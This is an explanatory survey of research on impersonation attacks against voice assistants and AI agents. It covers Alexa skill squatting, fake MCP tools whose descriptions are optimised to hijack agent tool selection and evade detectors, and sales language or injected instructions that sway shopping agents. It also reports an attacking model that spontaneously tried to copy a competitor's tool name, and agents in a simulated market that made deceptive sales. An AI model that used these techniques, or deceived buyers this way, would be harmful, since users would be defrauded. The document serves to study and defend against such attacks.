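Amazon and Google both reviewed skills before publication, but Zhang and colleagues got all six of their test skills approved. They also scanned Amazon's store for confusable names and flagged 4,718 of the 19,670 third-party skills. Excluding the many skills with identical names leaves 2,630 (13%), and most of those probably have innocent explanations. A few look deliberate, such as a skill with the invocation name "me a dog fact", which makes sense only as a way to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact" and want the popular skill "dog fact".

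In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues examined a much larger set of 90,194 different skills from seven countries' stores in 2020. They tested the review process by submitting skills under false company names. Amazon approved skills from "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings" but objected to "Philips", which suggests the result depended on the reviewer. They also published a trip planner and changed it after approval to ask for the user's phone number. Amazon did not review the change, because the code ran on the developer's own server.

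In the American store, 9,948 skills shared an invocation name with at least one other. Alexa tended to choose the one with more ratings, but a skill may have had more ratings because Alexa chose it. When 12 volunteers rated an older skill that Alexa was not choosing, Alexa continued to open a newer one with the same name.

Lentzsch and colleagues found little sign of malicious squatting and no systematic abuse. They searched for names that sound nearly identical and found 338 pairs, 85 of which they classed as potential squatting. Some developers had squatted on their own skills, apparently to catch more variations of the name. The researchers note that Amazon may have tightened its rules in response to the earlier studies. Their method would probably have missed names with an added "please", and a name doesn't reveal what a skill does with the information it collects.

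They also tested 36 of the similar pairs. In 28 cases Alexa opened the same skill whichever name they asked for, usually the one with the ordinary spelling. This fits the earlier experiments, because speech software tends to transcribe what it hears as common words. A squatter therefore does best against a brand with an unusual spelling. Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, lost users to Fish Geek, and one of them complained in a review that the skill had told them some fish have fangs. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had planned the mix-up.

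Amazon told Threatpost (2021) that it reviews skills for security before publication, monitors live ones, and blocks or quickly deactivates any offending skills it identifies. In its reply, Amazon did not explain why its reviewers had accepted false company names. Lentzsch and colleagues had recommended that Amazon verify developers' identities and use a sound or visual signal to tell users when a skill isn't Amazon's own, according to NC State University (2021).

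### Scanning names and checking identities

The scanner that Zhang and colleagues used could also check new names before publication. It converts each name into a sequence of sounds and calculates the cheapest way to turn one sequence into another. Swapping two sounds costs less if English speakers often swap them. The researchers measured this with 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations from a dictionary:

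cost of swapping sounds A and B = 1 − (times A and B replace each other) ÷ (times A occurs + times B occurs)

If A occurs 600 times, B occurs 400 times, and they replace each other 300 times, the cost is 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.7. The scanner also checks each name with common extra words added, such as "my" and "please".

The limit is hard to set. The 4,718 flagged skills each had a rival at a distance of 1 or less, but the names the assistants confused in the researchers' tests were further apart, at 1.8 for synthetic voices and 3.4 for human ones. A limit high enough to catch most real confusions would flag far more than a quarter of the store.

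Requiring unique names causes a different problem, as Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *SkillFence*, point out. Whoever registers "Fitbit" first could keep the fitness company out or demand money for the name. Human review isn't reliable either. The researchers submitted a skill called PhitBit, with links copied from the real Fitbit skill. At one point Amazon's reviewers reported that PhitBit didn't work, because their own spoken request had opened Fitbit. After several submissions they approved it. (The researchers never released it to the public.)

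SkillFence is a browser extension that works without changes to Amazon's store. It searches the user's browsing history and Android apps for companies that also have an Alexa skill. To find a company's genuine skill, it checks whether the company's website links to that skill's page in the store. An impostor can copy Fitbit's web address into its own listing, but it can't make Fitbit's website link back. The extension then enables the genuine skill and disables others that sound like it, so Alexa opens the genuine one.

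In a test with data from 116 users, SkillFence secured 90.83% of the skills they would need, but it also accepted 19.83% of the skills it should have rejected. In live trials with the skills it selected, wrong launches fell from 17 to none. It can't help with a company the user has never dealt with, or one whose website doesn't link to its skill, and it may disable a similar-sounding skill that the user wants later. It also needs access to the user's browsing history.

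None of this stops masquerading, so Zhang and colleagues built a detector that looks for replies resembling the assistant's own phrases and for requests that seem meant for the assistant or another skill. It caught all 25 attacks they constructed. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018), reports that the detector flagged 341 requests in real conversations from the live test, of which 326 were genuine attempts to switch. The researchers could not say how many attempts it missed.

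### What applies to AI agents?

The silent launch is the problem that carries over most directly to AI agents, because an agent that picks a tool and runs it gives the user no more chance to object than Alexa did. Vetting is also still weak, since a tool that runs on its publisher's own server can change after a registry has approved it. Agents make predictable errors too, but they invent names instead of mishearing them.

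Agents that receive typed requests can't mishear them, so the percentages from 2018 don't show how often such agents choose wrongly. The longest-match rule, which used only names, doesn't apply to them either. An agent can read the descriptions of both skills and may notice that "Capital One Please" doesn't come from the bank. But a fixed rule is easier to repair, because no single line of code determines which tool a language model prefers. Amazon could have ended the "please" attack for everyone by changing how it matched names.

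The possible losses are also larger with AI agents. A fake skill had to persuade the user to say or type something valuable, but an agent may already be logged in and able to pay.

Alexa itself is becoming such an agent. In February 2025 Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version built on generative AI, along with software kits that connect it to other companies' services and agents (Yoshitake, *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, 2025). In July 2026 Amazon added connections through MCP and a payment feature for voice purchases, according to iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026).

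Customers can browse the Alexa+ Store and enable add-ons themselves. Amazon's Natural Discovery system also suggests services based on the customer's situation and intent, with "no name recognition required". Amazon says it works directly with "select partners" to connect their services, which should make it harder for an impostor to get in than it was in 2018.

Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) gives the example of a customer who wants somewhere to have dinner and gets recommendations for nearby restaurants. That request contains no brand name for Alexa to mishear or an attacker to imitate, so an impostor would need a convincing description more than a similar name to be chosen. People can presumably still ask for a service by name, so misheard names may still cause some wrong launches.

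## How can a fake tool get an agent to choose it?

When a request doesn't name a company, an agent chooses a tool mainly by the names and descriptions that publishers supply.

### How an agent picks a tool

An agent with access to thousands of tools can't read every description for every request, so it narrows them down first. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process as retrieval followed by selection. In retrieval, a small language model converts the request and each tool's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system keeps the tools whose lists are most similar to the request's (five tools in most of the paper's tests). In selection, a larger model reads the names and descriptions of those tools and picks one.

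On a conference slide, Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a New Year's gift for under $80 with a rating of at least 4.5 stars. The retriever keeps GiftTool, ProductSearch and ProductComparison and leaves out tools for jobs like email, so the model has only three descriptions to compare.

An agent with a few tools can skip retrieval. In a basic MCP setup, the program that runs the agent puts the name and description of every installed tool into the model's instructions. But models choose less accurately from long lists. In tests for *Spoofing the Toolbox*, by Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), a model picked the right tool 81.7% of the time from a list of 10 and 62.5% of the time from a list of 40.

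Neither step involves checking what a tool does. Dai and colleagues point out that even after an agent runs a tool, it sees only the tool's reply. A fake file converter could return a good PDF and also send a copy of the file to the converter's maker, and the agent would see only the PDF.

### The attacker's problem

Dai and colleagues state the problem formally. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the attacker looks for the description d that makes this share as large as possible:

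share of requests q in Q for which M(q, T + d) = d

while keeping

Δ(d, b) ≤ η

Here q is one way of phrasing a task, and Q is the range of phrasings users might come up with. T is the set of descriptions of the agent's other tools, including the genuine one. M is the model, which takes a request and a set of descriptions and returns the description of the tool it chooses. In the second line, b is the genuine tool's description, Δ measures how much the two descriptions differ in meaning, and η is a small limit on that difference.

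For example, one database user may ask for the records created this month, and another for the users added in the past 30 days. If the model picks the fake tool for 80 of 100 such requests, the share is 0.8. The attacker can't see the real requests, so the description has to work for many phrasings. The limit on Δ rules out descriptions that would look odd next to a genuine one.

If the agent retrieves tools first, the fake also has to get through retrieval:

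success rate = chance that the retriever keeps the fake × chance that the model then chooses it

Dai and colleagues' own attack uses perplexity instead of calculating Δ. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so it is low for fluent, ordinary prose. The attack therefore favors descriptions that sound natural, whether or not their meaning stays close to that of the genuine description.

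### Copied names

The simplest fake copies a genuine tool and changes the name slightly, for example by adding a version number. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on ten models with real, working tools. The attack succeeded in 14.62% of trials on average, the lowest rate of the twelve attacks tested. Its success rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 35% for the small model Qwen3 8B.

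These rates probably understate how often the agents picked the copy. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose the copy and then followed a harmful instruction in a false error message. GPT-5 followed such instructions in only 1.31% of trials even when it had no genuine tool to choose instead, so its 0% is almost no evidence of which tool it picked.

In another of the benchmark's tests, the fake tool's description contained a line of promotion, and the tool asked for information it didn't need. GPT-5 supplied the information in 86.25% of trials, so it must have chosen the fake at least that often. When the researchers combined the same kind of promotion with the false error message, GPT-5's rate was 1.25%. Of the three chances, the second was high in at least one of these tests, and the third accounted for the difference between them.

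Agents could choose an exact copy over the genuine tool most of the time just because it comes first in the list. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools with the same function and the same description. GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. However, the copy's publisher may have no control over the order.

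The paired tools' names may have mattered as well as their position. The names ended in 1 and 2, and Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolTweak* that these numbers alone could produce very different rates of use. They suspect that models treat the number as a ranking. If so, a version number in a fake tool's name could help or hurt it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence called MCIP, a model trained to recognise risky exchanges between agents and tools. It cut the average success rate across all twelve attacks from 40.35% to 28.69%. It also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed under attack, from 56.50% to 48.91%, partly because it blocked calls that the tasks needed.

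### Honest wording can change the choice too

Publishers have good reasons to improve their descriptions, and agents respond to the improvements. Faghih and colleagues paired each original tool with one that worked identically but had an edited description, and tested each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. The table shows the results for the main edits, averaged over ten models.

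| Edit to the description | Correct use of edited tool | Correct use of original |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and a request to use the tool | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| Several edits combined | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Mention of a famous name | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| Usage example | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| Claimed number of users | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Longer text | 48.1% | 39.0% |
| More professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% |

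(The two figures in a row needn't add up to 100%, because a model could use both tools, use neither or make a mistake in the call.)

Adding a single sentence of praise had by far the largest effect. With the most successful version, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, but the combination was less effective across all ten models.

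A careful publisher should make some of these edits anyway. MCP guidance recommends usage examples, and a tool that claims to be actively maintained may really be. But the tools in each pair worked identically, so the models chose on wording alone, and they could not check whether a claim was true.

Claiming that a famous company made the tool is the edit closest to impersonation. With GPT-4.1, the version that named Google as the developer had a 66.7% share of correct use, against 46.5% for the original. Claiming active maintenance had a much larger effect, with 79.7% against 18.6%. The Google claim made no real difference with Qwen2.5-7B. A false brand may matter far more when the user has asked for that brand, which was not the case in these requests.

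### Commands to the agent

A fake tool's description can also include an explicit command to choose it. On their own, such commands often fail at retrieval because they don't resemble user requests. Shi and colleagues tried five kinds of hand-written command on GPT-4o, and none got the fake tool chosen in more than 32.14% of trials.

ToolHijacker splits the fake tool's description into two parts. The first describes the tool's function in terms that match likely requests, so that the retriever keeps it. The second is meant to make the model choose the tool. The attacker can't see the agent's model, retriever, tools or user requests, so they have to practise on a different model with invented tools and five invented requests. A program generates variations of the second part and keeps those that work best in these practice runs.

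The researchers tested ToolHijacker on seven tasks in each of two tool libraries, with 100 phrasings of each task. In the larger library, which had 9,650 genuine tools, the retriever kept the fake for 95.14% of requests, and GPT-4o chose it for 85.14%. When the retriever kept the fake, then, GPT-4o chose it about 89% of the time (85.14 ÷ 95.14). In the smaller library, with 199 genuine tools, GPT-4o chose it for 96.43% of requests. Claude 3 Haiku, the most resistant of the eight models, chose it at least 70% of the time.

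The first part of the fake tool's description helps it get past the retriever, and the second part gets the model to choose it. In one task, the model chose the fake 99% of the time when it had the full description. With only the first part, the retriever kept the fake every time, but the model chose it in 5% of cases. With only the second part, the retriever kept the fake in 65% of cases and the model chose it in 63% of all cases, so the model chose the fake nearly every time the retriever kept it.

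An attacker can also keep genuine tools from being retrieved. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) add several fake tools whose descriptions are so similar to likely requests that genuine tools don't reach the shortlist the model chooses from. Making the model better at choosing tools doesn't prevent this.

Shi and colleagues found that the defences of the time did little to stop ToolHijacker. Two models trained to ignore instructions in outside text, StruQ and SecAlign, still chose the fake tool in 87% to nearly 100% of trials. A detector that adds a simple instruction and checks whether the suspect text stops a model from following it missed every fake description. Filters based on perplexity did slightly better, but caught at most three of seven.

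The researchers' explanation is that their descriptions contain no obvious instructions. But when Dai and colleagues ran the attack themselves, the resulting descriptions did include instructions to always choose the tool. A language model they used to detect malicious descriptions flagged 85.3% of them on one benchmark and 78.7% on another. A user might also notice, since some programs, such as the coding agent Cline, show a tool's description before running the tool.

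### Advertising language

A less conspicuous approach borrows from advertising. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, consider a publisher who charges for a tool, or earns money from advertisements in it, and wants agents to prefer it to its competitors. By their estimate, this could shift more than $200,000 a year among web search tools alone. (Such a publisher need not be an impostor, but an impostor could use the same methods.)

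One attack puts crude praise at the start of a tool's name or description. In most settings tested, agents chose the tool every time, but a reviewer could easily spot the wording. A second version has GPT-4o rewrite the description in one of four advertising styles, called authoritative, emotional, exaggerated and subliminal. GPT-4o then produces variations and keeps the ones that look least suspicious. The attacker only needs control of the tool's own text and access to a language model.

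In a later comparison by Dai and colleagues, this method succeeded at most 51.06% of the time when the agent had ten tools, and at most 56.02% with twenty. This is probably because the method selects descriptions that look innocent without testing whether agents prefer them. In the same study, repeatedly rewording a description without guidance succeeded 40% of the time, so the advertising styles may add little to ordinary rewording.

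The results also differed when Dai and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' original experiment for four tools, each with a GPT and a Claude model. Wang and colleagues had reported 0% in five of these eight cases and 100% in one. The rerun produced 0% in one case and at least 50% in the other seven. Each figure is based on only ten requests, and the rerun used a newer Claude model.

### Rewriting by trial and error

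The most effective attacks test a description on an agent, rewrite it and test it again. In Sneh and colleagues' version, the attacker is a publisher who can see all the competing tools, a sample of users' requests and statistics on how often agents choose each tool. A language model uses this information to improve the tool's name and description over ten rounds.

The researchers tested this on ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five suitable tools for each. An unmodified tool got about 20% of requests, an equal share. The rewritten tool's share rose to 81.6% with DeepSeek's model but only to 34.0% with Llama 3.1. When the attacker had no access to requests or competing tools, the attack still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% with full information.

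Rewriting the tools often worked less well than adding a fixed passage of praise, of the kind that Faghih and colleagues had tested. Averaged over six models, tools with the same added passage received 65% of the requests, compared with 56% for the rewritten tools. Rewriting did better only with DeepSeek, even though its score was the best of ten rounds.

Rewriting did hold up better than the fixed passage against a defence in which the agent's own model paraphrased every description in neutral language before choosing. The fixed passage's average fell from 65% to 27%, not far above an equal share. The rewritten tools' average fell from 56% to 39%, but recovered to 49% when the attacker practised against the paraphrasing. The paraphrasing left names unchanged, so any praise in a name remained.

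Gemini, one of the attacking models, resorted to impersonation without being told to. When it failed to make its tool more popular, it tried to give the tool a competitor's name. The software rejected the name because it didn't allow duplicates.

Dai and colleagues' attack, published in October 2026, requires much less information. The attacker collects public descriptions of genuine tools, invents some requests and uses a model of their own as a practice agent. After each attempt, a rewriting model revises the fake tool's description, using a record of whether the practice agent chose the fake tool, the genuine one, an unrelated tool or nothing. The rewriting model also receives earlier descriptions that worked and others that failed, each with a score for how natural it sounds. A search takes about four and a half minutes per task, and the attacker can publish the finished description without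 contacting the target agent.

The fake tools succeeded in 83.23% of trials on average, and in up to 92.13% on GPT-5, which the attackers hadn't practised on. An agent might choose a plain copy of a genuine tool about half the time by chance, so 50% is a better baseline for these rates than zero.

The table compares this attack with four earlier ones. AMA also rewrites descriptions by trial and error, but it doesn't try to make them inconspicuous. The attention tag marks a genuine description as important. Success rates are averages for models that the attackers hadn't practised on, with ten tools to choose from. People ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6).

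| Description | Success rate | Average human ranking | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | – | 4.03 | – |
| Attention tag | 47.60% | 2.57 | 100% |
| Advertising language | 39.27% | 3.90 | 2.12% |
| AMA | 64.72% | 3.81 | 2.12% |
| ToolHijacker | 67.73% | 2.68 | 85.3% |
| Dai and colleagues' attack | 81.91% | 4.00 | 6.36% |

None of the five detectors tested flagged more than 4.25% of the new attack's descriptions on the researchers' own benchmark. The 6.36% in the table comes from MetaTool, an older benchmark.

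For the human rankings, Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people online. They prepared 20 sets of six descriptions, and five people ranked each set. The raters found only the attention tag and ToolHijacker significantly more suspicious than the genuine descriptions. The study was small and may understate how suspicious the subtler attacks look, because every set also contained two crude descriptions that probably drew the raters' suspicion. A user who approves a tool usually sees one description by itself, and may not read it closely.

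### Why descriptions are hard to police

A fake tool's description can be entirely accurate if the tool does the job it advertises and also does something harmful. Dai and colleagues print an example description that explains the tool's function correctly and adds some mild praise. A detector that looks for suspicious wording has very little to find, because the deception consists of leaving out the harmful behavior.

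Dai and colleagues also tried a stricter detector, PromptLocate, which looks for injected instructions in text. It flagged every genuine tool description. These descriptions tell an agent when and how to use a tool, so even honest ones look like instructions.

Length limits on tool descriptions help against some attacks. OpenAI rejects descriptions of more than 1,024 characters, according to *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied descriptions that also change what an agent sends to a tool, such as which file it opens. They found that a length limit cut one wordy attack's success rate from 81.2% to 31%. Their own attack needed only about 70 tokens (word fragments) and succeeded 95.32% of the time on one benchmark.

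*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes checking each call to a tool, not just the tool's description. One check is whether the tool's purpose fits the user's request, and another is whether the information in the call comes from a proper source. This should help when a description leads an agent away from what the user asked for. But a fake converter would presumably pass both checks if the user asked for the conversion and the agent sent the right file.

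That leaves the tool's code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built thousands of malicious tools and tested existing scanners on them. The scanners missed many of these and flagged many harmless tools. Code scanners also can't examine a tool that runs on its publisher's server if the publisher keeps the code private.

### From the laboratory to a user's computer

Hu and colleagues list three conditions for a successful attack: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does harm. These closely match the three chances from the beginning, and nearly all the experiments above measure only how often the agent selects the tool. If one in 1,000 users has installed a particular fake and their agents select it 83% of the time, it handles about 0.08% of the relevant requests across all users.

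Users mostly install tools by hand from public websites such as mcp.so, which lists more than 20,000. If a user installs only one tool for a job, the agent has no alternatives, so a fake doesn't need a clever description to be chosen. Its description has to persuade the user instead, and the experiments offer little evidence about how well that works. Dai and colleagues published a harmless version of their server on a public platform, and it was chosen every time in a simulated session, but that doesn't show how many people would have installed it.

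Installation protects users less when agents look for tools themselves, as personal assistants did when they fetched fake add-ons in Spira and colleagues' experiment. It also protects them less when a publisher can change a description after the user has approved the tool, which Shi and colleagues note is possible in MCP.

These tests are also limited because the fake and genuine tools usually do the same job equally well. The models had no good reason to prefer one, so small differences in wording could determine their choice. Real tools differ in price, speed and reliability, and an agent that remembers which ones worked may be harder to sway. When Dai and colleagues gave the agent three suitable genuine tools instead of one, their attack's success rate fell only from 88.65% to 75.88%. With three fakes against one genuine tool, it rose to 95.03%.

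The requests in these tests also rarely depend on who made the tool. For their own benchmark, Dai and colleagues removed requests that told the agent to use a particular tool, because those would have left it no choice to make. The results therefore apply best to requests like "convert this file". If a user asks for a particular company's tool, the agent can check the publisher, but only if it has a trustworthy way to find out who that is.

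Success also varies widely between models. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers tools that web pages offer to agents, including unnecessary ones that pose as a useful extra step. Three models called one such tool, which had a long description, in 35%, 0% and 72% of trials. Merely labelling a tool as read-only to make it seem safe worked 6% of the time on average.

The newest model Dai and colleagues tested was Qwen3.8-27B, which chose the fake in 75.18% of trials on both benchmarks. They didn't test the much stronger models available by late 2026, but greater ability may not solve the problem, since GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, chose the fake most often.

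## What makes a shopping agent prefer one listing over another?

A shopping agent has more to compare than an agent that chooses a tool. Besides the seller's text, it usually sees prices, ratings, review counts and badges, on listings ordered by the shop or search engine. A seller therefore has two separate aims, to get its page into the agent's search results and to get the agent to pick it from them. These are the first two of an impostor's three chances.

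### Getting into the results

Research on the first aim began with AI search engines, which read several web pages and write a single answer. In 2023 Aggarwal and colleagues tested ways of rewriting a page so that the answer would feature it more prominently, and called this generative engine optimisation. Adding statistics, quotations and sources raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%, while repeating search terms, an old tactic for ordinary search engines, did little. The search engine had already fetched the pages in these tests, so the results tell us more about how much an answer uses a page than about whether a search finds it.

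Two studies from 2024 addressed the second aim. Kumar and Lakkaraju moved a coffee machine up a model's recommendations by adding a computer-generated string of text to the machine's page. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr wrote pages that made commercial AI search assistants promote one seller's product and discredit its competitors'. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo note in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) that when more sellers used the trick, recommendation rates fell for all of them.

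A page can be easy to find when nobody else has written about its subject. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes on an article for his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, AI tools from OpenAI and Google were repeating it, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026). Germain's result is a better guide to the risk for little-known brands than for famous ones, because a fake shop for a famous brand of shoes has to compete with thousands of genuine pages. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that chatbots have shown shoppers sites that impersonate real retailers, and that smaller brands seem to suffer most.

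### A shop that shuffles its shelves

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues studied the second aim by itself. They built a mock shop with eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines. An agent searched for one kind, received a picture of eight products in two rows of four, and chose one to buy. Before each trial, the researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and added badges at random. They collected between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each of three models.

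They then fitted a standard model of choice, which gives every product a score:

score = position effect + badge effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

chance that the agent picks it = e^score ÷ the sum of e^score for all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop awards, adds 1.06 to a product's score and so multiplies e^score by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 10 to 90. The badge raises those odds to 29 to 90, or a 24% chance.

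The table shows how single changes affect a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen. The rows for reviews, price and low stock follow from the researchers' published coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
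| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Low-stock badge | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

(The low-stock effect could be chance for Claude and GPT-4.1.)

Position on the page also strongly affected which product the agents chose. Moving one product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 choose it about five times as often. For Claude and GPT-4.1, being in the first row instead of the second offset roughly a doubling of the price, but for Gemini it offset an increase of only about 17%. Across the three models, 77% of purchases came from the top half of the page, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list.

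On a marketplace such as Amazon, an impostor can set the price and write the description, but the platform controls the order of listings and the badges, and a new seller starts without reviews. On its own website, a fake shop can display any rating, review count or badge it likes, as the fake ALDI store did with its trust seals. The mock shop can't show whether an agent gives such a badge as much weight as one from a platform it knows, because all the badges in the mock shop came from the shop itself.

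The "sponsored" badge only slightly lowered a product's chance of being chosen. A similar label had a larger effect on tools in *Advertising to Agents* (2026). It cut selection of an optimised tool by 26 to 34 percentage points for four models, but four of the five models still chose that tool more than half the time.

The researchers also simulated a seller's response by having a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features, and then repeating the same 200 trials. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three quarters of the combinations of product and model, the rewriting had no statistically significant effect, but it gained 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini. An ordinary seller who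 tries this once will therefore probably gain nothing, but an attacker who can test versions against the same model can keep trying until one works.

Some of the gain may have come simply from having a model write the listing. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that models choosing between two items tended to prefer the one described by a model over the one described by a person, and that human judges showed less of this preference. An impostor can exploit this preference with almost no effort, but gains no advantage over honest sellers who also use AI to write their listings.

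A later poster by Besbes and colleagues listed Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The agents again preferred cheaper, better-rated and more reviewed products, were less likely to choose sponsored ones, and favoured the platform's own pick. The effect of a listing's position still differed from model to model, so a listing that suits one model may do badly after an update.

### What one sentence is worth

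Choice rates have a ceiling. If an agent picks a product 98% of the time with one claim and 99% with another, the rates don't show whether one claim is much stronger. Buecheler and colleagues therefore measured claims in money. They gave a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time:

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

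Here S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the added sentence when that product costs g per cent more. Suppose the share is 60% at a premium of 12% and 40% at a premium of 18%. A straight line between them crosses 50% at a premium of 15%, so the added sentence is worth 15% of the price.

The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products. In six conditions, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. Those six sentences looked similarly strong at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a pair of $100 headphones, the weakest would let the seller charge an extra $1.60 and the strongest an extra $21.40.

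Wording could matter even when the facts stayed the same. Saying that nine out of ten buyers keep a product, when the other listing said that one in ten returns it, earned one of the largest premiums. Other sentences add information, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product. A sensible buyer would give that claim some weight if it were true, but a dishonest seller gets the same benefit from making it falsely.

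The researchers put each product first in half the trials because the models tended to pick whichever came first. With this design, a model that always picks the first product, regardless of price, will pick each one exactly half the time and appear to value them equally. The researchers excluded one small Llama model from their comparisons between models because it behaved much like this.

Most of these models, including GPT-4o, are now old. The audit also covered Jev, which returns a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. Most of the sentences had little effect on Jev's choices, but the strongest claims of popularity still influenced them. Shulman's thesis on agents built with OpenAI's Operator also found that claims of popularity could make an agent buy the more expensive of two equally rated products, while scarcity messages had little effect.

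### Known brands against unknown ones

An impostor uses a brand's name, so its success depends partly on how much that name affects an agent's choice. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested this with skincare products and three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash). They offered each model one real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones, with identical prices, ratings, reviews and ingredients. A model that ignored names would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time, but these models picked it in all 670 valid trials.

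The real brand's advantage disappeared as soon as the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one in fewer than 5% of trials. The researchers estimated that an invented brand would win half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. Claude's choices were the hardest to change. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 22% of the time with Claude, 83% with Gemini and 92% with GPT. Results were similar for charging cables and batteries, although Anker's cables were harder to beat than Duracell's batteries.

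So the models mostly used the brand to break ties. Chu and Hou then kept the specifications equal and added one kind of sales language to the invented brand's description. The table shows how often that brand won. Without the added language, it won about 4% of the time.

| Added language | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as an invented clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% |
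| Customer testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Comparison with a higher price | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Warning of what the buyer will lose | 0% | 25% | 2% |

On average, the authority claims had as much effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% price cut, but they could also backfire. Claude chose the listing 13.8% of the time with a subtle claim and 55% with a moderate one, but only 8.8% with an aggressive one. Adding testimonials to the moderate claim reduced Claude's rate to 21.2%, while GPT chose the listing with the same combination 91.2% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model a shopper uses therefore can't rely on making the strongest claim.

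The results also depended on how many sellers made authority claims. When one invented brand made them, the real brand kept only 19.8% of the recommendations. It kept 55.0% when three did and 93.8% when all nine did, because the claims no longer distinguished any brand and the models went back to recommending the familiar name. If honest sellers all advertised this way, they would therefore make the method less effective for a dishonest newcomer, but not for an impostor, whose listing carries the familiar name.

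### Markets where the sellers lie

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses, from the first search through negotiation to payment. Unlike sellers in a mock shop, these businesses can answer questions and react to what buyers do. The researchers let 100 customers buy from 300 businesses, according to ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025).

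Some businesses tried to win customers with false credentials, claims of popularity, alarming stories about competitors, or injected instructions. None of these tactics affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected only by the most forceful injected instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it injected instructions. The two small models also paid that business more when it invented credentials or claimed to be popular.

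The customers tended to take the first acceptable offer, so a quick reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality did. An impostor could exploit this without lying, by replying automatically. Long lists didn't make the customers more careful, and even the leading models did badly with 100 search results to consider.

These were 2025 models. The nearest equivalent with newer models is *BazaarBench*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents and goods from a sample of eBay listings. The researchers ran it for 30 simulated days, then put a chosen model in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these agents made as sellers were completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the listing claimed. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other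 traders, the share rose to 33.4% on average, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling things the agents never had.

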